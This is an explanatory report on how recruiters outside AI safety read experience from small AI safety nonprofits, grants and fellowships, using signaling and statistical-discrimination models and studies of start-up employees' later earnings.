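# How employers outside AI safety read experience from small AI safety organizations, grants and fellowships

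## What does it mean for an employer to recognize someone's experience?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, including misuse by criminals or states and systems that escape their operators' control. In 2025 it employed perhaps 1,100 people full-time. Some work at large technology companies, universities and government bodies. Many others work at small AI safety organizations, which are nonprofits or young companies, usually with fewer than about 50 staff, whose main purpose is to reduce these risks. Others live on individual grants or spend a few months in a research fellowship. People often do this work early in their careers, and those who leave the field have to explain their experience to recruiters who may never have heard of the organization, grant or fellowship.

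In July 2022, a question first asked anonymously in a Facebook group appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. An early-career researcher was choosing between a job at one of the movement's organizations and a better-paid job outside it. The researcher imagined doing well as a "senior researcher" at such an organization, then being forced by circumstances to leave after a few years. The researcher asked whether a hiring manager in industry would believe the title, or would suspect a small fringe organization of title inflation and count the whole period as three years of junior experience at best. The researcher compared this to the third employee of a garage start-up who takes the title of chief technology officer and, after the company fails, finds that no mid-sized firm takes the title seriously.

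The question covered effective altruist organizations in general, some of which work on global poverty or farm animals. It also came four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer recruiters had reason to think about AI. The worry about a strange cause may therefore apply less to AI safety today, but the worry about titles still mostly applies.

An employer can recognize someone's experience only in part. It can count the years towards a job's required minimum but still place the applicant a grade lower, or grant the grade but offer less money. Full recognition would mean treating the years like equally good years at a firm the employer knows when deciding whom to interview, at what level to hire them and how much to pay them. Most disputes about whether safety work "counts" concern something short of full recognition.

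### The kinds of early work at issue

A job at a small nonprofit looks most like ordinary employment, though the contract may be short. *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, an advertisement from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) with a deadline of September 20, 2026, offered a one-year full-time contract that could become permanent. IAPS would hire either a Researcher, at $71,000 to $100,000, or a Senior Researcher, at $101,000 to $200,000. Prior experience helps set the salary and responsibility grows with seniority, so the senior title has some substance at IAPS, though a recruiter at a bank could not tell that from the title.

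Terms can also change quickly within one organization. Timaeus, a team of about 20, studies AI systems with a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. In January 2026, its *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles* advertised contracts at $50 to $100 an hour. These depended on grants of six months to a year, and Timaeus would not commit to anything longer without further funding. By April it was offering a choice between employment and contracting, at $80,000 to $200,000 a year. In both rounds, engineers reported to the director of engineering, and scientists to the director of research or a project lead. If two people joined in the same year with the same title, one could have been a contractor on a six-month grant and the other a salaried employee.

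FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with more than 40 staff, is near the upper end of what counts as small. Its *Research Engineer* advertisement lists a salary of $100,000 to $190,000, along with code review, pair programming, regular one-to-one meetings and credit as an author on papers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests whether advanced models pose serious threats, listed much higher pay, $285,548 to $428,581, for a cloud infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience. Nonprofit work in this field isn't always low-paid, at least for people who arrive with a record from elsewhere.

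An independent grant is money that a funder gives an individual to study or do research without an employer. BlueDot, a British organization that also runs AI safety courses, offers *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000, which require a full-time commitment. By November 2026 it had made 84, worth $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. Grantees send weekly updates, talk regularly with a contact at BlueDot and write a final report. This is a kind of supervision, but the agreement rules out any employment relationship and the money is not a salary. An American grantee therefore does not get a W-2, the tax form that can serve as proof of a past job. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 smaller "rapid" grants worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each, which is enough to pay for a project but too little to support someone for a year.

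Other funders work on a similar scale. The examples in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* range from three months of study for information-security certificates to a professor's one-year sabbatical. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines* gives the example of someone receiving $30,000 for six months of full-time self-study. By default, a grantee who takes a full-time job early must return part of the money. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants to people and projects from 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. In August 2026 its parent, EA Funds, announced that the fund was closing and that a successor would typically make grants below $150,000. A recruiter who looks up the funder on an older résumé may therefore find that it has closed or changed its name.

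A fellowship is a funded programme, lasting weeks or months, in which a participant does a project under a mentor. MATS, in Berkeley and London, has trained more than 600 people. The AI company Anthropic runs its own fellowship, as does Pivotal Research in London. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs one called Astra. SPAR fits this definition only loosely, because it is part-time and remote and, as of April 2025, did not pay its participants.

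| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Mentor and research manager |
| Anthropic, 2026 cohorts | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Anthropic researchers |
| Constellation (Astra) | 5 months in the strategy and governance stream | $8,400 a month | Weekly meetings with a senior expert and with a research manager |
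| Pivotal Research, early 2026 | 9 weeks | £6,000–8,000 in all, plus meals and help with housing | Mentor and research management |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months, part-time | None as of April 2025 | Mentor |

Some stays last much longer than the table suggests. MATS fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed, so a "12-week" fellowship can last more than a year. The terms are also improving. The MATS cohort that finished on December 4, 2026 had 10 weeks at $5,000 a month. Titles are used as loosely here as elsewhere. For example, Pivotal recruited both "research fellows" and "senior research fellows" for the same nine weeks.

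Someone who has held a job can list an employer, a title and dates on a résumé, and usually has a manager who can give a reference. A fellow can list a programme, which the recruiter may not know, and a mentor, whose employer the recruiter may know very well. Fellows often have a paper to list too; over 80% of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced one. A grantee has little to work with and has to write the entry from the funder's name, a description of the project and any results.

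### Having a skill and showing it

People in the field discuss these choices in terms of career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials, reputation and savings that improve a person's later options. Some of these transfer between employers better than others. Savings are worth the same everywhere, but a good reputation among AI safety grantmakers helps a lot with a grant application and hardly at all with a job application to an insurance company. So someone can leave a small organization with plenty of career capital and still have a poor chance of being hired by a particular employer.

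Even a skill that a new employer wants may not help an applicant much at first. Imagine an engineer who spends two years at a six-person nonprofit building highly reliable systems in private code. A recruiter sees only a job title and the name of an organization they don't recognize. The engineer's experience lacks what this report calls legibility, which is how easily an employer who doesn't know a person's past workplace can judge what the person did there and how well.

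Recruiters who cannot see ability directly infer it from signals, which are observable facts such as a degree or a known employer. The economist Michael Spence set out the logic in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), using an example with two kinds of worker. One kind produces 1 unit of value and the other produces 2. Education doesn't raise the output of either, but an amount *y* of it costs the first kind *y* and the second only *y*/2, because abler people find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everybody else. The less able workers do better without the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, that is, if *y\** is above 1. The abler workers do better with it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2. At any threshold between 1 and 2, only the abler workers get the education, so employers who take it as a mark of ability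 are right.

A place on a selective fellowship could work in the same way, since stronger applicants find it easier to win one. But employers in Spence's model recognize education and have learned from past hires what it predicts. Recruiters know this about a degree from a famous university. If they don't know a fellowship, they can't tell whether it admitted one applicant in twenty or all of them, so a place on it doesn't help them identify stronger applicants.

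Legibility is separate from whether the skill is useful to the new employer. Gary Becker, in *Human Capital* (1964), distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which does so only at the firm that provides it. For AI safety, the more useful distinction is between general skills, which many employers will pay for, and field-specific skills, which are valued mainly inside one field. One job can build both. An engineer at Timaeus works with PyTorch, a software library that many companies use to build neural networks. The engineer also learns about "susceptibilities", the quantities Timaeus uses to find structure inside those networks, which few other employers have a use for.

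How general a skill is and how easily an employer can see it are separate matters. The engineer whose code is private has a general skill that outsiders cannot see. A researcher with a prize-winning paper on an obscure question in AI safety has visible proof of ability, but much of that ability is in something the employer does not need. Advice to "build transferable skills" helps the researcher but not the engineer, who already has them.

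Becker's theory also predicts that workers pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn, because a firm has little reason to fund skills that a worker can take to a competitor. In AI safety fellowships, by contrast, donors or a company such as Anthropic pay for training that participants are free to take elsewhere. If the fellowship taught general skills, a fellow who later leaves the field may have paid less for them than a junior employee would have.

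### Which employers are outside the field

Here, a mainstream employer is one that does not hire chiefly for AI safety, such as a technology firm, bank, consultancy, university, government department or large charity. Size and prestige don't determine whether an employer counts as mainstream. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it isn't mainstream in this sense because it recruits people to work on AI safety. A job offer from the institute is therefore little evidence of how the Treasury would judge the same résumé.

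Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, are partly inside AI safety and partly outside it. Their safety teams know the small organizations firsthand, and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mentor at MATS, so these teams have little need to guess what an entry on a résumé means. The same companies also hire accountants, salespeople and engineers for ordinary products, and a recruiter for those roles may know no more about AI safety fellowships than one at a bank. Anthropic's own fellowship now includes work both inside and outside AI safety. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, by mid-2026 it had separate workstreams for AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

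A list of where people went next can be misleading if it names only their employers. Counting every hire by a frontier company as outside recognition makes experience at small safety organizations look more portable than it is, while counting none of them leaves out real moves into ordinary engineering. It makes more sense to classify each hire by role, but published lists of employers seldom include roles.

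### The evidence that would settle the matter

The most direct test would be an audit study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in one feature and compare the replies. One version might show two years as a research engineer at an obscure AI safety nonprofit, and another the same duties at an equally obscure software company. A third, naming a famous company, would help to separate the penalty for an unknown employer from any penalty for AI safety work. Researchers would need about 3,200 applications of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in interview invitations from 10% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level. The study would show who gets an interview, but not the grade or salary that employers settle on afterwards.

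Career histories could fill that gap if they included a comparison group. People who choose AI safety at 23 probably differ from their classmates in ambition, savings and willingness to take risks, so comparing the two groups' later salaries would be misleading. Applicants who narrowly missed a place on a fellowship are a better comparison group, because they closely resemble those who narrowly won one. A programme that kept its admission scores could trace both groups five or ten years later and compare their pay and seniority, including at mainstream employers.

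Neither kind of study appears to exist for AI safety. The remaining evidence is first-person accounts, research on other small or unfamiliar employers, and the programmes' own alumni counts. The programmes want to show that they bring people into the field, and their counts measure that. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni now work in AI safety and security, but this figure doesn't show whether the other quarter wanted to leave or how employers elsewhere received them.

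## How does a recruiter judge an organization they have never heard of?

When recruiters have never heard of an organization, they judge someone who worked there by starting from what they expect of similar applicants. They adjust that expectation only as far as they trust the applicant's record. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The term comes up most often in research on race and sex, but the same reasoning applies to any visible fact about an applicant, including the name of their last employer.

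### The recruiter's estimate as a formula

In a standard version, which the economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain discussed in 1977, the recruiter's estimate of someone's skill is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × record + (1 − *w*) × group average

*w* = skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance)

The record is how able the applicant looks on paper. The group average is the skill the recruiter expects of a typical applicant with that background. Skill variance measures how much applicants differ in actual skill. Noise variance measures how much a record tends to differ from the applicant's actual skill because of luck, exaggeration or the recruiter's misreading. When there is little noise, *w* is close to 1 and the recruiter takes the record almost at face value, but as noise increases, *w* gets closer to 0 and the recruiter comes to treat everyone in the group as roughly average.

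Suppose applicants' skill averages 60 with a variance of 100, and a recruiter interviews anyone they estimate at 70 or more. Two applicants both have records that score 80. One worked at a company the recruiter knows well, so the noise variance is only 50, *w* is 100/150, or two-thirds, and the estimate is 73.3. The other worked at an AI safety nonprofit the recruiter has never heard of, so the noise variance is 300, *w* is 100/400, or one quarter, and the estimate is 65. Only the applicant from the known company gets an interview, though the two may be equally good. The nonprofit applicant would need a record that scores 100 to reach an estimate of 70, while the company applicant would need only 75.

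The applicant from the nonprofit loses out because their record is well above average and the recruiter doesn't quite believe it, not because the recruiter has anything against the nonprofit. The same doubt would help someone with a poor record. The recruiter would estimate an applicant with a record of 40 at 46.7 if they came from the known company and at 55 if they came from the nonprofit. Coming from an unknown organization therefore does the most harm to strong applicants who apply to selective employers. A less selective employer, with a bar of 62, would interview both of the people with a record of 80.

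A recruiter may also have an opinion about the group average. If they have heard that the nonprofit hires very selectively and expect its staff to average 70, the estimate rises to 72.5 and the applicant gets an interview, even though the record is as hard to read as before. If they see the nonprofit as a fringe outfit whose staff average 55, the estimate falls to about 61. So an organization's reputation can help or hurt its former staff separately from how well outsiders understand their work.

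### What the unknown name costs at each stage

Most applications end at the résumé screen. *Applying While Black* (2025), by Parasurama, Leung and Koppman, covers two American technology firms that received 1.06 million applications for 5,523 openings posted between 2012 and 2018, about 190 per opening. A recruiter reading that many applications has little time to look up an unfamiliar organization, and the applicant isn't there to explain it. *Robust Identities or Non-Entities?* (2002), by Zuckerman, Kim and colleagues, quotes a Hollywood talent agent on how agents and casting directors sort actors' résumés: "there is no real thought going into this." At this stage the full 8.3-point gap in the example applies, and it is enough to end the application.

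A hiring manager usually knows the work better than a recruiter does. Someone who builds machine-learning systems can often tell from a project's description how hard it was, regardless of who funded it. If that knowledge cut the noise variance in the example from 300 to 100, the estimate for the applicant from the nonprofit would rise from 65 to 70, which only just meets the bar. A manager with that much doubt may still offer the lower of two grades. At some firms, including the two that Parasurama and colleagues studied, hiring managers do the first screen themselves, but their knowledge helps the applicant only if they have time to read past the employer's name.

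In an interview or a work test, the employer sees the applicant's ability directly. Suppose both applicants in the example had taken a work test with a noise variance of 50, and both had scored 80. Combining those scores with the recruiter's earlier estimates would give 76 for the applicant from the known company and 74 for the applicant from the nonprofit, shrinking the gap from 8.3 points to 2. A second test with the same result would shrink it to 0.9. But the applicant from the nonprofit was at 65 after the résumé screen and never reached the test. An employer who tests everybody before reading résumés would hire from a different pool than one who reads résumés first.

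References normally come last, when the employer has nearly decided, so they mostly have to confirm what the employer has already seen. An unfamiliar organization can still weaken a reference, because praise from the director of a six-person nonprofit is hard to interpret if the employer doesn't know the director or how good the other five people are. A recommendation from one of the employer's current staff is more useful, since it can arrive before the résumé screen, when the employer knows least about the applicant. Only about 2% of the applicants to the two technology firms had one.

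### Titles that outsiders discount

Someone who replied to the 2022 forum question about the "senior researcher" title said they would give little weight to a title such as president, director or chief executive at an organization the applicant had founded with friends, because the applicant had probably chosen it themselves. For a moderately impressive title at an organization they had never heard of, they would consider what the organization did, how large it was and what the applicant's role had been. They thought managing a team of four at a 25-person company that had survived for several years was "fine", though less impressive than being a manager at Pepsi or Volkswagen. Other things equal, they would much rather interview a project manager from an unknown company than its founder and chief executive.

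This is one person's opinion, but it fits Spence's reasoning about signals. A title that anybody can adopt doesn't distinguish able people from the rest. A modest title is more informative if someone other than the applicant decided to grant it. (Experiments with former founders, which come up later in connection with founding an organization, test the harsher part of this view.)

The reply also set the condition that the 25-person company had survived by being at least somewhat profitable, rather than by constantly spending investors' money. Profit suggests that the company's customers valued what it did. An AI safety nonprofit cannot easily meet this condition, because it survives by winning grants. Another person in the same discussion thought an organization's credibility would depend on things like its age, its number of employees and outside endorsement, such as a large grant or an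 academic affiliation. A university's name would help with most recruiters, but a grant from a funder they don't know might not.

FAR.AI, which has more than 40 staff, would pass the forum reply's size test, but a three-person organization with a "research director" would not. The writer added that how much they discounted a title would depend on how much effort they put into understanding the role. If other readers do the same, titles are discounted most at the résumé screen, where readers spend the least effort.

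### Is the loss concentrated at the first screen?

If recruiters reason as the formula describes, work histories should strongly affect who gets a first call and matter less once the employer has met the applicant. Parasurama and colleagues had data on both stages. They mainly wanted to explain why Black applicants received fewer callbacks than white applicants, which required measuring how employers respond to work histories in general. They analysed 490,918 applications for 3,683 full-time jobs in the United States, all from people who listed at least three past jobs. They used a language model trained on résumés to score how closely the skills and tasks in each résumé matched those in the job advertisement. On this measure, data science has a similarity of 0.71 to data engineering and 0.17 to DNA sequencing.

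Of all applicants, 24% got a callback. Among people with similar education and experience who applied for the same job, those who matched the job more closely by 0.1 had a callback rate 5.19 percentage points higher. An extra year of experience was associated with an increase of only about 0.3 points. Employers also preferred applicants whose past jobs resembled one another, with a callback rate 1.47 points higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity. Both preferences were weaker when a current employee had referred the applicant. The study's main results, which concern race as well as work histories, were weaker at the interview and offer stages.

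That pattern is consistent with the formula, but it doesn't prove that interviewers care less about work histories. Applicants who got an interview despite a poorly matched résumé presumably had some other strength, which would narrow the differences among interviewees even if interviewers cared about work histories as much as screeners did. The match score also ignores the employer's name, so a research engineer from an unknown nonprofit could score highly if their résumé described the same tasks as the advertisement. The study therefore measures how much unrelated experience hurts an applicant's chances. An unknown employer might hurt them further when the recruiter can't tell what its staff do.

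An experiment with companies that recruit at the University of Pennsylvania came closer to testing the effect of the name itself. In 2016 and 2017, 72 employers each rated 40 invented student résumés, knowing that the researchers would use the ratings to match the employers with real candidates. On a ten-point scale, employers' interest was 0.9 to 1.0 points higher when a student's main internship was at a prestigious firm rather than an ordinary one. Raising the student's grade-point average by about 0.4 had the same effect. Adding a list of programming languages and statistical software made no detectable difference, perhaps because any student can write such a list. The prestigious internships also had different titles and duties, so the firm's name may explain only part of the gap. The invented students had only a summer or two of experience, and employers may weigh names differently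 for someone who has worked for years.

Even brief experience can affect whether an applicant gets an interview. In *College major, internship experience, and employment opportunities*, an audit study of business-related openings, listing an internship on the résumé raised the interview rate by 14%. The data suggested that signaling was the most likely reason. The effect was larger for applicants without a business degree, whose other qualifications were less obviously relevant to the job. This result may not apply to AI safety fellowships, because many recruiters would not know how to interpret one, while every recruiter knows what an internship is.

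The Pennsylvania experiment and the internship audit measured only employers' first reactions to a résumé. They support the claim that the first screen matters, but only the data from the two technology firms provide evidence on whether the effect fades afterwards.

### Is it concentrated early in a career?

The formula also implies that a first impression should matter less as evidence accumulates. Altonji and Pierret (2001) tested this in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, using a long-running American survey whose members had taken an aptitude test when they were young. Employers could see a worker's schooling but normally not the test score. If employers start by guessing from schooling and then learn how good each worker is, the score should have little relation to pay at first and a stronger one later, while schooling should come to matter less.

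Among 2,976 young men, a one standard deviation higher score on a test whose results employers couldn't see made almost no difference to starting pay but went with about 7% higher pay after ten years. Over the same period, the premium for an extra year of schooling fell from 8.3% to 6.0%, although that fall narrowly missed the usual 5% level of statistical significance. The wages of a man's brother or sister, which employers also couldn't see, had no clear link with his starting pay but a strong link with his pay ten years later.

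These results agree with the prediction and suggest that employers learn slowly. A worker whom they underestimate at 23 may still be catching up at 30. The comparison with AI safety is also weak because Altonji and Pierret assume that every employer can see how well a worker has performed. Other employers can't see the work of an engineer who has spent five good years writing private code at a small nonprofit. They may start to correct their first impression of that engineer only after the engineer moves to a mainstream employer.

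Research on famous employers fits the prediction less well. *I used to work at Goldman Sachs!* (Bidwell, Won and colleagues, 2015) studied people with business degrees who worked in investment banking, and ranked banks by prestige from 1 to 50 using survey data from the careers company Vault. The prestigious banks could recruit abler graduates without paying them more at first, because the graduates valued the name. According to Quartz's *The downside of being Goldman Sachs*, the pay advantage at high-status banks didn't appear in full until people had about five years' experience, and these banks paid vice-presidents 15% more than lower-status banks did.

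Bidwell and colleagues think workers can bid up their wages because a job at a famous bank signals ability. Promotion there strengthens the signal, since other banks know that the person has succeeded among strong competitors. If they are right, people without a famous employer's name lose little pay at the start and more as the years go by. Quartz offers another possible explanation, that prestigious banks charge their clients more and so can afford to pay more. The figures also cover pay at these banks, not what other employers offered people when they left. The effect may be smaller in other industries, since banks probably know far more about one another's standards than a typical software company knows about its competitors'.

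The two sets of findings can both be right. Someone's schooling is fixed, and it matters less as an employer watches them work. A well-known employer's name can gain value each year that a person stays and wins promotion. If so, the disadvantage of coming from an unknown organization should shrink once someone moves to an employer who can observe them directly. It could grow while they remain at the unknown organization, because their peers elsewhere are getting promotions that outsiders understand.

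### Careers that fit no standard sequence

Some people come to AI safety from physics or law, spend a few months on a fellowship, and then do a grant-funded project before they find a job. Even a recruiter who knew every organization on such a résumé might wonder whether the person sticks with anything.

Leung (2014), in *Dilettante or Renaissance Person?*, studied this doubt among freelancers on Elance, a website where clients posted jobs and freelancers bid for them. The data covered 268,000 bids for 20,000 jobs, according to a summary by the company Cornerstone OnDemand. Leung counted two kinds of work as similar if they often appeared together in freelancers' histories, then scored each freelancer from 0 to 1 on how far apart their successive jobs were. Clients preferred freelancers who had moved between similar jobs to those who had always done the same thing, but above a score of 0.18,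 more variety reduced a freelancer's chance of winning the job. The average score was 0.41, so many freelancers had moved around more than clients liked. In the press release *Tricks of the trade* (2014), Leung interprets small steps between related jobs as a sign of commitment.

An erratic history hurt freelancers less if they had a longer record on the site or had already worked with the client. Both results support the idea that clients rely less on guesses from a résumé when they have direct evidence. But they come from short online contracts, where a client risks much less than an employer does in hiring someone permanently. Leung counts two jobs as similar when many people have done both, so by that measure a move from AI safety research to, say, risk management at a bank would look erratic until enough people had made it.

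A very consistent career can also hurt a person's chances of getting work. Zuckerman and colleagues studied typecasting among 32,141 actors who had film roles in 1992–94, measuring how heavily each had concentrated on one genre and checking who worked again in 1995–97. Among newcomers, going from average to very high concentration raised the estimated chance of working again from 16.4% to 21.3%. Among actors who had appeared in films before 1992, it lowered the chance from 38.4% to 33.5%. They favour the explanation that casting directors can't easily tell a versatile newcomer from one who is no good at anything, so being known for one genre helps newcomers. Established actors have already shown that they can act, so being known for one genre mainly restricts the roles they are offered.

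Someone leaving AI safety is like an actor who wants to change genre. Very high concentration in action films raised an actor's chance of working mainly in action films from 5.3% to 22.7%, but cut the chance of working mostly outside them from 17.4% to 11.8%. Concentration in thrillers cut established actors' chance of working outside the genre from 42% to 36%, but did not clearly reduce newcomers' chance. This goes against the prediction that specializing limits actors' options early in a career. An unfamiliar employer's name may matter less as other evidence about a candidate builds up, but a reputation for doing only one kind of work can become a bigger obstacle.

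Typecasting is probably worse for actors than for AI safety researchers, because casting depends partly on looks and on what audiences will accept, and formal qualifications count for little. Zuckerman and colleagues expected the effect to be weaker where credentials can show a person's range. A machine-learning engineer with a computer science degree can present several years at an AI safety nonprofit as engineering, which technology firms hire for. Someone whose only job title for eight years has been "AI governance researcher" has a harder time, because many mainstream employers have no similar vacancy.

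## What happens to people who start out at small, young employers in other fields?

A recruiter's doubts do little harm if another employer soon makes a good offer, so researchers have to follow people for years to find out whether time at a small, unfamiliar employer does lasting damage. Economists and sociologists have done this for start-ups, which, like small AI safety organizations, are usually young, have few staff and often ask people to do work outside their job descriptions. In the most detailed of these studies, people who joined small start-ups earned less on average over the next ten years than similar people who joined large, older firms.

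### Ten years of earnings in Denmark

*Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?* (Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) used a Danish register that links every legal resident to their employers and annual earnings. The researchers followed full-time employees aged 18 to 50 who changed employers from 1992 onwards, each for ten years. They counted any firm no more than four years old as a start-up, and anyone who joined one stayed in the start-up group even if they left after a year. They excluded founders by dropping anyone who owned part of the firm or had worked there from its first day.

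Start-up hires earned about 17% less over the ten years than people who joined older firms, or about $58,000. But they had earned less before they joined, so some of the gap would have appeared wherever they worked. Sorenson and colleagues therefore matched each of them with two people who had moved in the same year to a firm that was more than four years old and had more than 50 employees. All three had the same sex, year of birth, years of education and previous occupation, and nearly the same earnings the year before. Start-up hires earned 8% less than their matches, or about $27,000, so just over half of the original gap came from whom start-ups hire.

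People who joined a start-up with fewer than 50 employees earned 10–15% less than their matches, depending on the method, while those who joined one that had already passed 50 earned 2–4% more. The gain faded after about four years, but the loss was still there after 20 years, the longest period the data allowed.

In the main comparison, joining a small firm reduced later earnings by about 10% if the firm was a start-up and about 9% if it was more than four years old. So the employer's size seems to matter more than its age, and a ten-year-old AI safety nonprofit with 15 staff may be no better for its employees' later earnings than a new one. People with postgraduate degrees also lost earnings, 13% at small start-ups and 20% at small older firms, and they gained nothing by joining a larger start-up.

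### Why the loss lasts

Much of the loss came from unemployment. Start-ups close more often than older firms, and their former staff were out of work more often and for longer. When Sorenson and colleagues controlled for the share of each year people worked, the loss from joining a small start-up fell from 10% to 2%. Time out of work reduced earnings by more than the missed pay, probably because people lost seniority and had to bargain for their next job while unemployed. Employers don't seem to have penalized people for the closure itself. People who left a firm in the year it closed earned about 1% more afterwards than others who had changed employers.

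The other explanation is that people who start at small firms tend to stay at small firms. Danish job changers were more than 140% likelier to move to a firm of similar size than they would have been if moves were random. The most common paths after joining a small start-up were these:

| What happened next | Share of hires | Ten-year earnings against similar people at large, older firms |
|---|---|---|
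| Stayed, and the firm remained small | 45% | −1.5% |
| Stayed, and the firm grew large | 3% | +2% |
| Moved to another small start-up | 27% | −21% |
| Moved to a small, older firm | 12% | −12% |
| Started a business | 7% | −22% |

Only about 6% of people followed any other path, including a move to a large firm. Hardly anyone's loss was close to the 10% average. Nearly half the people lost very little, while the 27% who moved to another small start-up account for about 60% of the total loss.

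The Danish register records job moves but not applications, so the rarity of moves to large firms doesn't prove that large employers look down on experience at small ones. A person whom ten large firms rejected looks the same in the data as one who never applied. Sorenson and colleagues suspect that start-up staff do a bit of everything and have less time to develop the specialized skills that large firms pay for. If so, large employers may understand the applicants' experience well but have less use for it. The data can't distinguish this from a legibility problem, in which applicants have the skills but recruiters can't see them.

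An existing preference for start-ups is unlikely to explain the lower earnings, although some people will accept less money to stay at small workplaces. To test this, the researchers looked at which kinds of firm were hiring. When small start-ups happened to be doing much of the hiring in someone's industry and region, that person was more likely to join one, whatever they preferred. Using these chance differences in hiring, the researchers estimated a loss of about 14%, no smaller than in the main comparison. People could still have come to like small firms after joining one, and then looked for another.

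The few who did reach large, older firms earned about 2% more than their matches, once the researchers allowed for time out of work. That would make sense if employers' doubts mainly affect whom they hire and have little effect on later pay. But people who made such an unusual move were probably stronger than the average start-up employee, so the premium is weak evidence of how a large firm would treat a typical one. Employers' judgement and workers' preferences probably both contribute to the pattern, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

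### Does broad early responsibility pay off?

Starting at a small, young employer could plausibly help a career instead. A business graduate might become chief marketing officer of a start-up when a large company would have made them a regional brand manager. If the start-up grows, the graduate reaches a senior position early, and if it fails, they have learned how the parts of a business fit together, which is useful in management. In Denmark, people whose small start-up grew large earned only 2% more, and they were only 3% of those hired.

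*Pay, Employment, and Dynamics of Young Firms* (Babina, Ma and colleagues, 2019) offers better support for start-ups. It uses US Census records covering 7.1 million workers and 345,000 firms between 1990 and 2006. Workers at firms up to three years old earned about 26% less than workers at older firms. Comparing the same people's pay at different employers cut the gap to about 8%, so most of it arose because young firms tend to employ people who earn less wherever they work. Allowing for workers' age and education reduced it to about 7.5%. When each firm's pay was also compared with what the same firm paid at other ages, young firms paid 0.7% more. Babina and colleagues interpret this premium as compensation for the risk that a young firm will close. Among college-educated workers and in high-technology industries, the premium was too small to distinguish from zero.

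The Census and Danish results seem to conflict because the two studies measure different things. The Census study covers what people earned while they worked at a young firm, not what happened to them later. Its last step also removes lasting differences between firms, so the 0.7% premium is only how much more a firm pays when it is young than the same firm pays later. Many young firms pay badly throughout their lives, so someone choosing between a typical young firm and a typical older one would face something closer to the 7.5% penalty.

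Some groups do better. *Who Works for Startups?* (Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2011), an early draft of related research, found that young employees at young firms earned more than young employees at older firms. Ouimet and Zarutskie suggested that young firms place more value on qualities such as willingness to take risks. Kim (2018) found that Massachusetts Institute of Technology graduates who joined start-ups with venture capital started on about 10% more pay than those who joined established firms, though most of the difference reflected the graduates' ability. These graduates may resemble AI safety researchers more than the average Danish employee does, but starting pay can't show whether the advantage lasted. In Britain, Adrjan (2018) found that young firms paid new hires slightly more, but that pay then grew faster at older firms.

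German data are less encouraging. In *Does working at a start-up pay off?*, Fackler, Hölscher and colleagues (2021) followed about 110,000 people for ten years after they joined firms in their first year of business between 2000 and 2004. From the second year onwards, they earned about €4,000 a year less, or roughly 20%, than similar people who joined firms at least five years old. The gap lasted for the rest of the ten years. Their daily pay in full-time work was about 15% lower, so unemployment explains only part of the difference. The new firms had an average of 2.6 employees. When the researchers compared only workplaces with at most 20 employees, the earnings gap shrank by more than half.

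Fackler and colleagues also tested whether a start-up can serve as a stepping stone. They looked at people who left within five years, at least two years before any closure, and found another job within 90 days. These people earned about €3,000 a year more than others who had joined start-ups, but still less than people who had joined older firms at the outset. People who stayed at their start-up fell further behind those who stayed at an older firm as time went on, whereas in Denmark staying had cost little. The youngest workers lost the least, about €2,000 a year.

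In Chile, the outcome depended heavily on whether the firm survived. García-Trujillo, González-Prieto and Silva (2023), in *Startup Employment and Career Trajectories*, found that joining a firm in its first year reduced earnings by 6.7% over five years, and about half of this came from more time outside formal employment. If the start-up survived for five years, the loss was 1%, and people who joined the most successful start-ups earned more than those at the average established firm, though nobody can know in advance which firms these will be. Among Chileans over 25, the loss shrank with age, the reverse of the German pattern, so it remains unsettled whether people should take this kind of risk early in their careers.

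In *Career Consequences of Firm Heterogeneity for Young Workers*, Arellano-Bover (2020) found that in Spain, a year of experience at one of the largest firms raised later pay by about 2.5 percentage points more than a year elsewhere. If broad responsibility at a small employer taught people more than a narrow job at a large one, later employers should pay more for the small-employer experience instead. He also used chance variation in large firms' hiring to estimate the effect of a person's first employer. A first employer twice the size raised lifetime income by about 9% and led to jobs at larger employers later. The benefit remained for people who were unemployed between their first and second jobs. That suggests they had learned more, since unemployment would have erased much of any advantage that came only from starting in a better job.

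The 9% figure mainly reflects less educated people from less urban areas, whose first job depended most on which employers were hiring. It may therefore be too high for someone with a doctorate in computer science. An employer's size is also a crude guide to what a person will learn there. Later research involving Arellano-Bover found that firms differ greatly in how much their staff learn, but that their visible characteristics only mildly predict it.

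### When an employer fails

The lack of stigma from failed firms in Denmark may not extend to senior people in professions that care about rank. Rider and Negro (2015), in *Organizational Failure and Intraprofessional Status Loss*, traced 224 partners of a prominent law firm to their next employers. According to the Oakdale Leader's *Prestigious law degrees provide career insurance study says*, the firm closed in 2003, and 80% of the partners joined lower-status firms.

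Partners were more likely to lose status if they had spent longer in the failed firm's partnership and less likely if they had degrees from prestigious schools, regardless of how productive they had been. The degrees seem to have protected people decades into their careers, even though degrees usually matter less as employers learn how well someone works. This may be because a degree keeps its value when an employer closes.

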